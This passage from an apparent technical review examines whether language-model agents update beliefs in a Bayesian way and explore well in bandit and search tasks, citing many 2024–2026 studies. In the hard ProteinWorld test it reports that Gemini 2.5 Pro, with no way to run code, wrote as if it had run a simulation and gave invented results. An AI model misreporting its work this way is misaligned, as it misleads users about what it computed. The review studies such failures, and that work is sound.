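Filbry and colleagues then tested sequential updating in two games. In 20 Questions, the model has to identify one of 40 animals. The reference posterior comes from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer is for each animal, so the game tests self-consistency. In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model has to output a posterior that has a correct value. The prompt gives a prior over eight kinds of protein, the exact distribution of their attributes, and the results of up to six experiments. The proteins are fictional, so pretraining can't help.

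They report two measures. The first is the divergence between the exact posterior and the model's posterior, given the same evidence. The second is the gap between the final probability the model assigns to the true answer and the one assigned by a Bayesian program that plays a separate game. This gap includes the harm from the model choosing worse experiments.

Without reasoning, all five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B) did badly in both games, and each model's gap to the Bayesian program rose above 30 percentage points. Filbry and colleagues describe this as success rates falling by at least 30%, but the gap is the difference between the probabilities that the program and the model put on the true answer. With a gap that large, if the program puts 0.9 on the true answer, the model puts less than 0.6 on it.

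In one example with four proteins, a uniform prior and one measurement, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 and the only serious alternative 0.357, when the correct values were 0.967 and 0.033. It got both exactly right when it could reason by writing out its calculations before answering. Across the simple version of ProteinWorld, the two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact posterior when they could reason, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the calculation was complete. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Models with and without reasoning are harder to compare in this test, because Filbry and colleagues read token probabilities from models without reasoning and written probabilities from models with it.

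These results show that some language models can do Bayesian inference in context. They don't show that a language model has a useful prior, since the prompt contained the prior and every formula needed for the likelihood. An agent in an unfamiliar task has to supply these itself. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the models kept checking correct answers for thousands of tokens, and an agent would do this in every round.

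In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no closed formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and named the right remedy, which is to simulate many random cases and average them. It had no means of running a simulation, but wrote as though it had run one and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations instead. With a Python environment, it wrote a correct program and ran it. Its answers in one example were these:

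| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros are the most harmful errors for an agent, because by Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With code, the total variation distance from the reference is below 0.02. Part of that difference may be noise in the reference, which is a simulation with 30,000 samples per protein, compared with a million in Gemini's program. Gemma 4 31B, which also had no code environment, didn't invent any output.

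Filbry and colleagues tested no OpenAI or Anthropic models, and no Gemini model newer than 2.5 Pro. They did use GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 to edit their text and code.

### Bayesian teaching

Another approach is to train the model to update correctly. Filbry and colleagues cite the example of *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, in which Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to imitate Bayesian updates in sequential tasks.

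Such a teacher could be useful because it removes the noise from the training labels. A decision-pretrained transformer has to estimate a posterior, such as the 0.8 in the two-task example, from labels that each name a single arm. Estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,600 examples of the same history. If the training target is the posterior itself, every example gives 0.8. The ideal model is the same in both cases, but approximating it takes far less data when the target is the posterior.

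A teacher of this kind needs an explicit prior over a family of tasks. For tasks in that family, the bounds for wrong priors would then apply to a known distribution, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. The fine-tuned model may also update well on other tasks, but the training target doesn't guarantee it.

### Stated probabilities, token probabilities and actions

Suppose a prompted agent faces the earlier bandit, in which a known arm always pays 0.5 and the other arm always pays either 0.9, with probability 0.4, or 0.1, with probability 0.6. If the prompt asks how likely the other arm is to pay 0.9, the model may write "0.4", which is a stated probability. If the prompt asks for that arm's next payment, the model assigns a token probability to each possible answer, and these need not be 0.4 and 0.6. If the prompt asks for a choice of arm, the output is an action, and its probability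 may differ from both the stated probability and the token probabilities.

Most of the tests above concern the first two quantities. Falck and colleagues sampled tokens and Chlon and colleagues read their probabilities, while ProteinWorld uses stated probabilities. In ProteinWorld, outside code chose every experiment based on the model's stated posterior, so the model took no actions. Filbry and colleagues did let models with reasoning choose their own questions in a further comparison on 20 Questions, but they measured how often the models identified the animal and didn't compare the models' probabilities of asking each question with a posterior. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats whether beliefs explain actions as a separate question from whether they obey the laws of probability. Stated beliefs can explain choices without forming a valid probability distribution.

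The regret proofs for posterior sampling require the agent to pick each arm with the probability that it is the best arm. In the example, the agent must start by picking the uncertain arm with probability 0.4. An agent can state this probability correctly and still always choose the known arm, because the uncertain arm's average reward is only 0.42. It then acts like the posterior-mean planner described earlier and has linear regret, although its posterior is exact throughout. The definition that Chen and colleagues used for decision-pretrained transformers also restricts only the action distribution, so a model can satisfy it without an explicit posterior. Liu and colleagues similarly warn, when they assume posterior alignment, that even if the model predicts perfectly, someone must still instruct it to maximise long-term value.

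Better reasoning could even widen the gap. A reasoning model's action probabilities are an average over the different calculations it might write out. If every calculation correctly arrives at 0.42, the model always chooses the known arm. A model that sometimes made arithmetic mistakes would occasionally try the other arm.

A separate program can close the gap by drawing an option at random with the stated probabilities. The theorems then apply with the prior written in the prompt, but their regret bounds gain a term for errors in the stated posterior, which can be large. If each protein in Gemma's example called for a different action, sampling from the answer Gemma gave without reasoning would pick the less likely of the two main candidates 36% of the time, compared with 3% for posterior sampling.

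## Experiments on exploration by prompted language models

Researchers measure a prompted agent's regret by letting the model choose actions and recording how much reward it loses relative to the best action. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Their main bandit had five arms. The best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. An easier version had four arms, with probabilities of 0.75 for the best arm and 0.25 for the others.

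In every round the prompt described the task and the history so far, and the model picked an arm. Five features of the prompt could vary, which makes 32 designs:

- a story about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements
- neutral wording or a hint to balance exploration and exploitation
- the history as a raw list or as counts and averages for each arm
- an answer that names one arm or gives a probability for every arm
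- an answer with or without written reasoning

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The one combination that succeeded on the five-armed bandit was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the buttons story, the hint, the summarised history and a repeated request for written reasoning. The same setup failed with the raw list in place of the summary.

### What average reward hides

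Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure. In a suffix failure, the agent never picks the best arm again after some round. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps picking all arms about equally often. They measured this evenness as the number of arms times the share of rounds spent on the least-used arm, so perfectly equal use scores 1. These are some of their results for 100 rounds, with rewards rescaled so that 0 means always picking a worse arm and 1 means always picking the best:

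| Agent | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Evenness | Rounds on the arm with the best record | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

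Judged by reward, the basic prompt beat both standard algorithms, although half of its runs had abandoned the best arm. An agent that settles on the best arm at once in half of its runs and never finds it in the others has an average score of 0.5, however long the runs are. Thompson sampling scores about the same after 100 rounds because it is still exploring, but its score then rises towards 1. Noise also makes short runs hard to compare. With ten runs of 100 rounds, chance alone gives the average score a standard error of about 0.08, so even the uniform-like agent's 0.33 is less than two standard errors below Thompson sampling's 0.47.

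Differences appeared in longer runs. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of the 20 runs with the basic prompt ended in suffix failure, and the prompt's reward was well below that of the standard algorithms. Over 200 rounds, the agents that gave probabilities also earned much less, because their choices didn't become more concentrated over time.

The failures break different assumptions of the regret proofs. In the runs where an outside program drew the arm from GPT-4's stated probabilities, the sampling was correct but the updating failed, because the probabilities did not concentrate on the better arm as evidence arrived. When the basic prompt contained a summarised history, GPT-4 picked the arm with the best record in 99% of rounds and had suffix failures in 60% of runs. In that setting it acted like the posterior-mean planner described earlier, which uses its evidence but never samples.

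The agent given the basic prompt with the raw history is harder to classify. It chose the arm with the best record in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling did, so greedy choices can't fully explain its failure. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) calls the share of such rounds the exploitation rate and uses it alongside regret. On its own, this rate would have made the failing agent look exploratory. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that single-round measures depend heavily on how the history was produced. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of histories generated by random pulls, but in only 9% of histories it had generated itself.

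### From a fixed chance of lock-in to linear regret

Suppose that with probability $q$ an agent has settled permanently, by round $t_0$, on an arm that pays $\Delta$ less than the best. In those runs it loses $\Delta$ in every later round, and regret is never negative in the other runs, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ge q\,\Delta\,(T-t_0).$$

With $q=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the agent loses at least 0.1 per round on average, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The rate $\sqrt{5T}$, ignoring constants, gives a regret of 224 over the same number of rounds. The two are equal at 500 rounds, so a 100-round experiment is much too short to show the difference. If the prior assigns such bandits positive probability, the Bayesian regret is also linear.

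For the greedy algorithm, $q$ doesn't shrink because the agent can abandon the best arm permanently after one trial. It tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward. In the five-armed bandit, the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its trial with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-0.6^4=0.87$. When both happen, the agent never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average is 0 and the other arm's average stays positive however badly it does later. This happens in at least $0.4\times0.87=35\%$ of runs. The simulated figure is higher, at 48%, because the agent can also get stuck in other ways.

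It is less certain that a language model's lock-in is permanent. An agent that returned to the best arm once every 100 rounds on average would still go 50 rounds without choosing it 61% of the time. The runs of 500 rounds make such slow exploration a less likely explanation, but no finite run can rule it out.

### Low regret when the model sees every outcome

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results in a different setting. In its main experiments, the losses can change from round to round, even in a way designed to hurt the agent. After each round, the agent sees the loss of every action, including those it didn't choose. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. In many of these problems, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The same was true in repeated games, where the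 players' behaviour often settled into an equilibrium. In some simple cases, however, GPT-4's regret did not grow this slowly.

This is consistent with the bandit results, because full feedback removes the need to explore. The greedy algorithm gets stuck on a worse arm only if it never observes the best arm again, and here it observes every arm's reward in each round.

Randomness still matters because an opponent can exploit a predictable agent. With two actions, the opponent can give a loss of 1 to the action the agent will choose next and 0 to the other. The agent then loses $T$ over $T$ rounds, while one of the two fixed actions loses at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoids this by adding random noise to each action's total past loss and choosing the action with the lowest result. Park and colleagues show that, under assumptions about pretraining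 data from human decision-makers, a language model would behave like this algorithm. Their theory explains low regret without assuming posterior sampling, but it gives no reason to expect exploration in a bandit.

### Rigid choices and temperature

Raising the temperature might prevent lock-in if lock-in occurs because a model's most likely answer is the same every time. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested this with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials, and in each trial the model chose between Planet X and Planet Y. The model had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason in writing.

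When both planets paid with probability 0.25, the models almost always began with X, and in most runs they then stayed with one planet. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least four fifths of the time in between 90% and 97% of runs. This strong bias does not reduce reward, since neither planet is better.

In the other condition, planet X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and planet Y with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trials, and GPT-4.1 had low regret, collecting 73.2 rewards out of an expected maximum of 75. However, the models also tended to try X, the better planet, first, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the initial preference is wrong.

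Wang and colleagues report that temperature and top-p had little effect overall. Two of their four settings could hardly have had any effect, because they used top-p sampling, described earlier, with a cutoff of 0.5. If nearly all the probability is on X and Y, one of them reaches the cutoff alone, so the model always gives the more probable answer, whatever the temperature.

Even without that cutoff, temperature has little effect on a confident model. If the scores (logits) of two answers differ by $g$, the less likely one has probability

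$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g/\tau}}$$

at temperature $\tau$. For $g=10$, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases this from 0.005% to 0.7%. The exception in the experiment was Gemini at temperature 2. It switched planets after 32% of its wins, and its rewards in the unequal condition fell from 74.2 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of the total and could directly cost about two rewards.

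Thompson sampling, by contrast, tries an arm less often as evidence builds up against it. Raising the temperature doesn't have this effect unless the model's own probabilities already reflect the evidence, so adding noise alone doesn't satisfy the posterior-sampling assumption. An agent that picks the worse planet 5% of the time forever loses an average of 0.025 per trial, so its regret again grows linearly.

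### Locking on to one peer

An agent that delegates work to other agents also faces a bandit problem. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, for 50 rounds in each of 30 runs. One peer answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. UCB used both peers but favoured the better one. The language models usually gave nearly all their questions to one peer, which in many runs was the worse one.

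The prompt summarised each peer's record, asked the model to reason carefully and pointed out that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Much the same aids had worked for GPT-4 in the 2024 bandit, so that success was evidently fragile. Choi and colleagues also cite EVOLvE, a 2025 evaluation by Nie, Su and colleagues, as evidence of insufficient exploration in bandits.

Choosing the worse peer isn't always a sign of bad exploration here. Even after 25 questions to each peer, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. No agent could reliably identify the better peer in 50 rounds, and an agent with so little time may reasonably commit early. But when one peer succeeded with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.5, Qwen still often gave nearly every question to the worse one. A shortage of evidence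 can't explain that behavior, which violates the updating assumption. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often settled on one peer.

In a larger test, ten copies of Qwen each held different passages of text and had to find out which of the others could help with a question. Agents that chose peers themselves, with an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation, had higher regret than agents that picked peers at random.

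### Knowing the rule and following it

A model may fail to explore because it can't work out the right action, or because it works out the right action but doesn't take it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) distinguishes these failures by checking the model's written reasoning and its action separately against the UCB rule, under which the right action can be an arm the agent hasn't tried yet. Gemma 2 27B gave a correct rationale 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it still acted greedily, choosing the best of the arms it had already tried.

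The same work describes a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the context. This could lead a model to keep choosing an action after a few early pulls, even without any reward to justify it. Further training on rewards reduced both greediness and frequency bias, but some of the frequency bias remained.

An agent that gives a correct rationale but then takes the wrong action violates the planning assumption in the proofs. If it keeps doing this, the regret bound gains a linear term, however good its beliefs are.

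Choi and colleagues tried to identify which step fails by having Qwen choose between two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, 50% of runs locked in. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23.3%, and having an outside calculator supply the scores reduced it to zero. So this model could follow the rule when it didn't have to do the arithmetic. The result for Gemma suggests a different weakness, because its reasoning was usually right but its action wasn't.

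### Option names as a prior

Presenting a bandit problem to a language model as text requires labels for the arms. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three arms average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and varied only their labels. Some labels were meaningless codes. Others ranked the arms as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either truthfully or with the top and bottom labels swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the maximum possible, so 1 means choosing the worst arm every time. The rewards had no noise, and each condition had ten runs.

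| Agent | Meaningless codes | Truthful ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo had a regret of 1.00 with swapped ranks, although trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini was harder to mislead with ranks. But when the labels described clothes and Gemini had to match them to a user's climate and preferences, its regret was 0.07 with helpful labels and 0.56 with misleading ones.

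The failure starts with the prior. Relying on labels is sensible if they are usually right. Taken at face value, Qwen's figures imply that its reliance on ranks gives lower average regret than UCB as long as the ranks are misleading in fewer than about 19% of tasks. In 78% of runs, a true posterior sampler that assigned only a 1% probability to another arm being better would also go 25 rounds without trying one. In a short experiment, it is therefore hard to distinguish a sampler with a bad prior from an agent that doesn't sample at all. The sampler would eventually try the other arms.

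The models also explored considerably more when Austin and colleagues made the rewards negative, shifting the averages to −25, −50 and −75 while keeping the differences between arms the same. A prior could explain this as well, because an agent that expects positive rewards would, after a loss, expect the untried arms to be better.

Warning the models that labels might mislead usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. Adding an instruction to explore clearly increased the number of arms the models tried. Neither instruction specifies how much to trust a particular label, as a correct prior would.

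### Reasoning models and larger search problems

An agent can earn too little because it never found the good options or because it made poor use of what it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these causes by computing $R_{\text{opt}}$, the reward an ideal decision-maker could have earned from the agent's discoveries. If $R_{\max}$ is the best possible reward and $R$ the agent's own, then

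$$R_{\max}-R=(R_{\max}-R_{\text{opt}})+(R_{\text{opt}}-R).$$

The bracket containing $R_{\max}$ is the loss from poor exploration, and the other bracket is the loss from poor exploitation. By this measure, models with stronger reasoning tended to explore better.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation on separate tasks. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, though often too slow or expensive. With tools and summaries, cheaper models improved on tasks of medium difficulty, but all the models did worse than a simple linear regression. Language models did help with exploring very large sets of actions with meaningful descriptions, where they could suggest good candidates to try.

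Later results show that reasoning hasn't removed the problem. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat the language models on every task at every budget. In one task, finding the highest point of a hidden function, the models often settled near a local peak and used most of their remaining queries around it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents roamed text environments without an assigned task, and Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5% of the checkpoints that measure exploration.

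Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on models from 2026 in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven search problems, such as finding a good protein variant or set of reaction conditions. In each of ten cycles, the model proposed three to ten experiments, and a program looked up their results in published data. They compared the language models with algorithms that use statistical models to predict each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that prediction.

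With reasoning switched on, the language models chose candidates with less uncertain predicted results than any algorithm that uses such predictions did. Their proposals also stayed closer to earlier experiments than those of every comparison method except one, which changes a single feature of the best candidate so far. Reasoning made the models explore less, even though 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploration. Akke and colleagues had another language model score how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore. The scores had zero correlation with the novelty and rarity of the proposals that followed, and a weak positive correlation with how much of the search space those proposals newly covered.

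They conclude that the models try to explore but fail. An explicit instruction to explore changed none of their measures, though it had worked in the three-armed bandits of Austin and colleagues. The size of the problem probably explains the difference. With three arms, exploring means picking the one you haven't tried. The largest protein dataset has 159,129 candidates, nearly all untried, and the model has to work out where its own uncertainty is greatest. A posterior sampler does this automatically, because its draws vary most where there is little evidence. Giving the models an outside estimate of uncertainty partly helped.

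Akke and colleagues also applied the martingale test to beliefs that the judging model extracted from the traces. Such extraction is noisy, and noise alone can make a perfect Bayesian fail. If the measured belief is the true belief $b$ plus an independent error $e$, then a high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The regression of the next change on the current reading has the slope

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

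instead of zero. With an error variance a quarter as large as the variance of the true beliefs, the slope is −0.2, which looks like overreaction. After correcting for this, they still found that all five models overreacted to new data, most of all in the first update. So these agents fall short on updating as well as on sampling.

It is less clear whether that made them bad at the task. The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no configuration beat it on average. With at most 100 experiments, staying near a good candidate can be a sound strategy, and knowledge of chemistry can make up for weak exploration. The square-root bounds describe what happens as the number of rounds grows, and ten cycles are too few to show that. None of these experiments involved a deployed agent, and Austin and colleagues list realistic deployment as untested.

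## How preference tuning and reinforcement learning change an agent's randomness

Nearly all the prompted models that explored too little were chat or reasoning models, which developers train further after pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation of a text the right probability, which gives some reason to expect the model's outputs to be as spread out as its uncertainty. Later training rewards outputs that people or automatic checkers rate highly, and a model can get high ratings with outputs that vary very little.

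Posterior sampling needs the right amount of randomness. If an arm has a 10% chance of being the best, the agent must choose it 10% of the time, and less often as evidence against it builds up. The decision-pretrained transformer had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Lee and colleagues found that it explored very well when they sampled its actions instead of always taking the most likely one.

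### The optimum of preference tuning

In preference tuning, people compare or rate a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. The usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward $r(y)$ to the ratings. Starting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it then looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

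where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$, so the optimum is $\pi^*$.

This formula doesn't always sharpen the distribution. It multiplies the odds of response $y$ against response $y'$ by $e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$, so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, and a higher reward for the less likely response brings the two probabilities closer together. The distribution sharpens when responses that were already likely also tend to get higher rewards.

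Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings have this property, because people like familiar text. They model the reward as $r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally good responses, tuning raises each response's probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. A test of whether $\alpha$ is positive used 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings, with each pair matched on prompt and correctness score. Raters found the likelier response more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured the likelihood. The fit used likelihood per token, but the formula applies to whole responses, so these estimates don't convert directly into a value of $\gamma$.

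Suppose $\alpha=2\beta$, so that $\gamma=3$ and tuning cubes the odds. A sampler that should try an arm with probability 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. Cubing them gives 1 to 729, which is a probability of 1/730, or about 0.0014. The expected wait for a trial rises from 10 rounds to 730, and in a run of 500 rounds the tuned agent has a 50% chance of never trying the arm.

Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0.5, and an uncertain arm's reward is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise. Over an unlimited horizon, posterior sampling loses 0.72 in expectation, while the sharpened agent loses about 30. The sharpened agent does eventually try the uncertain arm, unlike an agent using one of the approximate posteriors described earlier that rule out an option entirely. However, few real agents run long enough to benefit.

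The example assumes that the reference model's action probabilities were a posterior. It also assumes that the sharpening carries over from ordinary text to arm names, which human raters rarely judge.

### Diversity before and after tuning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known early evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was clearly worse after post-training. Kirk and colleagues also reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses.

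Zhang and colleagues later measured how much diversity is lost at each stage of training. They had successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, continue poems, and measured diversity by how little the continuations resembled each other in meaning. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the objective above without a separate reward model. Each stage roughly halved diversity. The supervised stage used no preference ratings, so a bias in those ratings can't be the whole explanation.

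Other results disagree about the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, so that after DPO 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark each get answers that all mean the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can have too much diversity as well as too little, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both. It is less favourable about preference optimisation, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include the raters' preference for conventional text.

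None of these measurements compares the spread of a model's outputs with a correct posterior. There is no right probability for a line of poetry, and a model that always gives the same answer to a factual question may know the answer. Calibration plots are more relevant to agents, but they cover question answering, where the model doesn't have to choose which evidence to collect.

### Entropy collapse in training for reasoning

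Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Many of these training recipes drop the penalty $\beta$, leaving expected reward as the only objective. Expected reward does not depend on how the model divides its probability between two correct solutions, so the objective does nothing to keep that probability spread out. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, describe the usual result as a premature collapse of the model's entropy, after which its attempts at a problem look more and more alike.

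Entropy collapse also slows the training itself. A common algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem and computes for each answer

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With 16 answers per problem, as in these experiments, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time learns nothing from 85% of its groups on that problem.

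Adding randomness back doesn't reliably help. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models and averaged each model's scores over six mathematics benchmarks. Compared with plain GRPO, an entropy bonus lowered the average by 0.6 points for one model and 2.4 for the other. Raising the temperature whenever entropy fell too far lowered one model's average by 1.5 points and raised the other's by 0.4.

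Akke and colleagues found that their models explored less with reasoning switched on. This result does not show whether reinforcement learning causes the weak exploration of reasoning models, because it is not a comparison of the same model before and after that training.

### Reinforcement learning on decision tasks

An agent can explore without being random. UCB and the Bayes-optimal agent described earlier both choose their arms deterministically. A model trained to maximize its total reward over whole bandit runs could in principle learn to explore while its entropy falls.

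There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes an agent explore more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the arms in 50 rounds of a ten-armed bandit when they reasoned in writing, and no model tried more than about a quarter when it did not. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on the rewards increased exploration, though it remained suboptimal. The frequency bias described earlier, which was strong in the 2-billion-parameter model, may come from pretraining, since models trained to imitate behaviour are known for a similar bias. If so, later training corrects the bias rather than causing it.

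Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, paint a more mixed picture. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on five-armed bandits with Gaussian rewards, either by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of UCB or by reinforcement learning. One version of the latter rewarded the model for each choice that matched UCB's. They then ran 64 test episodes of 300 rounds, six times the training length:

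| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Rounds on the arm with the best record | Runs without the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |

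Training clearly improved the agents and made them greedier. The evidence that it made them more prone to lock-in is weaker than the percentages make it look, because 9% is six runs out of 64 and UCB had three such runs.

The model's written reasoning is better evidence. UCB adds to an arm's average reward a margin of $C\sqrt{\log t/N_a}$, where $t$ is the round and $N_a$ the number of pulls of that arm. The agent trained to match UCB nearly always wrote down a different margin,

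$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_a+1)}{N_a}},$$

which doesn't grow while the arm is left alone. With $C=0.5$, an arm that paid 0 on its only pull has a score of 0.42 forever. If another arm's average stays at 0.5, an agent that follows this formula never goes back. Under UCB's own formula with two arms, it would go back after about ten rounds. The learned rule thus has a fixed chance of permanent lock-in and therefore linear regret, although over 300 rounds it earned slightly more than its teacher. Chen and colleagues suggest an explanation: late in a run UCB mostly picks the arm with the best record anyway, so a model can match most of its choices by being greedy.

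### Base and tuned models on the same bandit

Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same bandits would show how much of the failure to explore comes from tuning, but there are very few such comparisons. The untrained Qwen in the table above doesn't help, because it was already instruction-tuned.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran 35 language models, all now old, through tests from cognitive psychology. One was a two-armed bandit in which the model saw four rewards and then made one or six choices. Most of the well-known models earned more than people while exploring less. The exception was the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Its level of random exploration was higher than people's and markedly different from its base model's, the opposite of what the sharpening account predicts.

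This evidence comes from only one pair of models, though, and their outputs were deterministic because the temperature was 0. The "randomness" must be the part of their choices that the fitted statistical model couldn't explain from the rewards, and a language model that misreads its history would also score highly on this measure. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained checkpoints on reasoning problems. Refining their earlier attempts mostly helped the tuned checkpoints or did no harm, while base models stayed near their baseline or got worse. This fits the view that base models have more untried approaches left to sample, but it doesn't measure exploration under uncertainty.

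Tuning may explain much of the problem or hardly any of it. To settle this, one could give successive checkpoints of an open model such as Tulu 3 the same bandit histories and compare each checkpoint's probabilities for the arms with a Thompson sampler's. If sharpening is the cause, the log-odds at later checkpoints should be a roughly constant multiple of the base model's.

### Raising the temperature

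If tuning cubes the odds, a temperature of 3 can undo it for an agent that answers with one token, but only if one first discards every token that isn't the name of an arm. Temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ before rescaling, so a temperature of 3 takes odds of 1 to 729 back to 1 to 9. It also makes the other tokens more likely. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, each with a score (logit) 20 below that of the favourite arm. Their combined probability is 0.02% at temperature 1 and 99% at temperature 3. One would also need to know the exponent to choose the right temperature.

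Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested several temperatures with Llama 3.1 8B on the five-armed bandit of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where the best arm pays with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. These are the results after 500 rounds, with 20 runs for each version of the language model:

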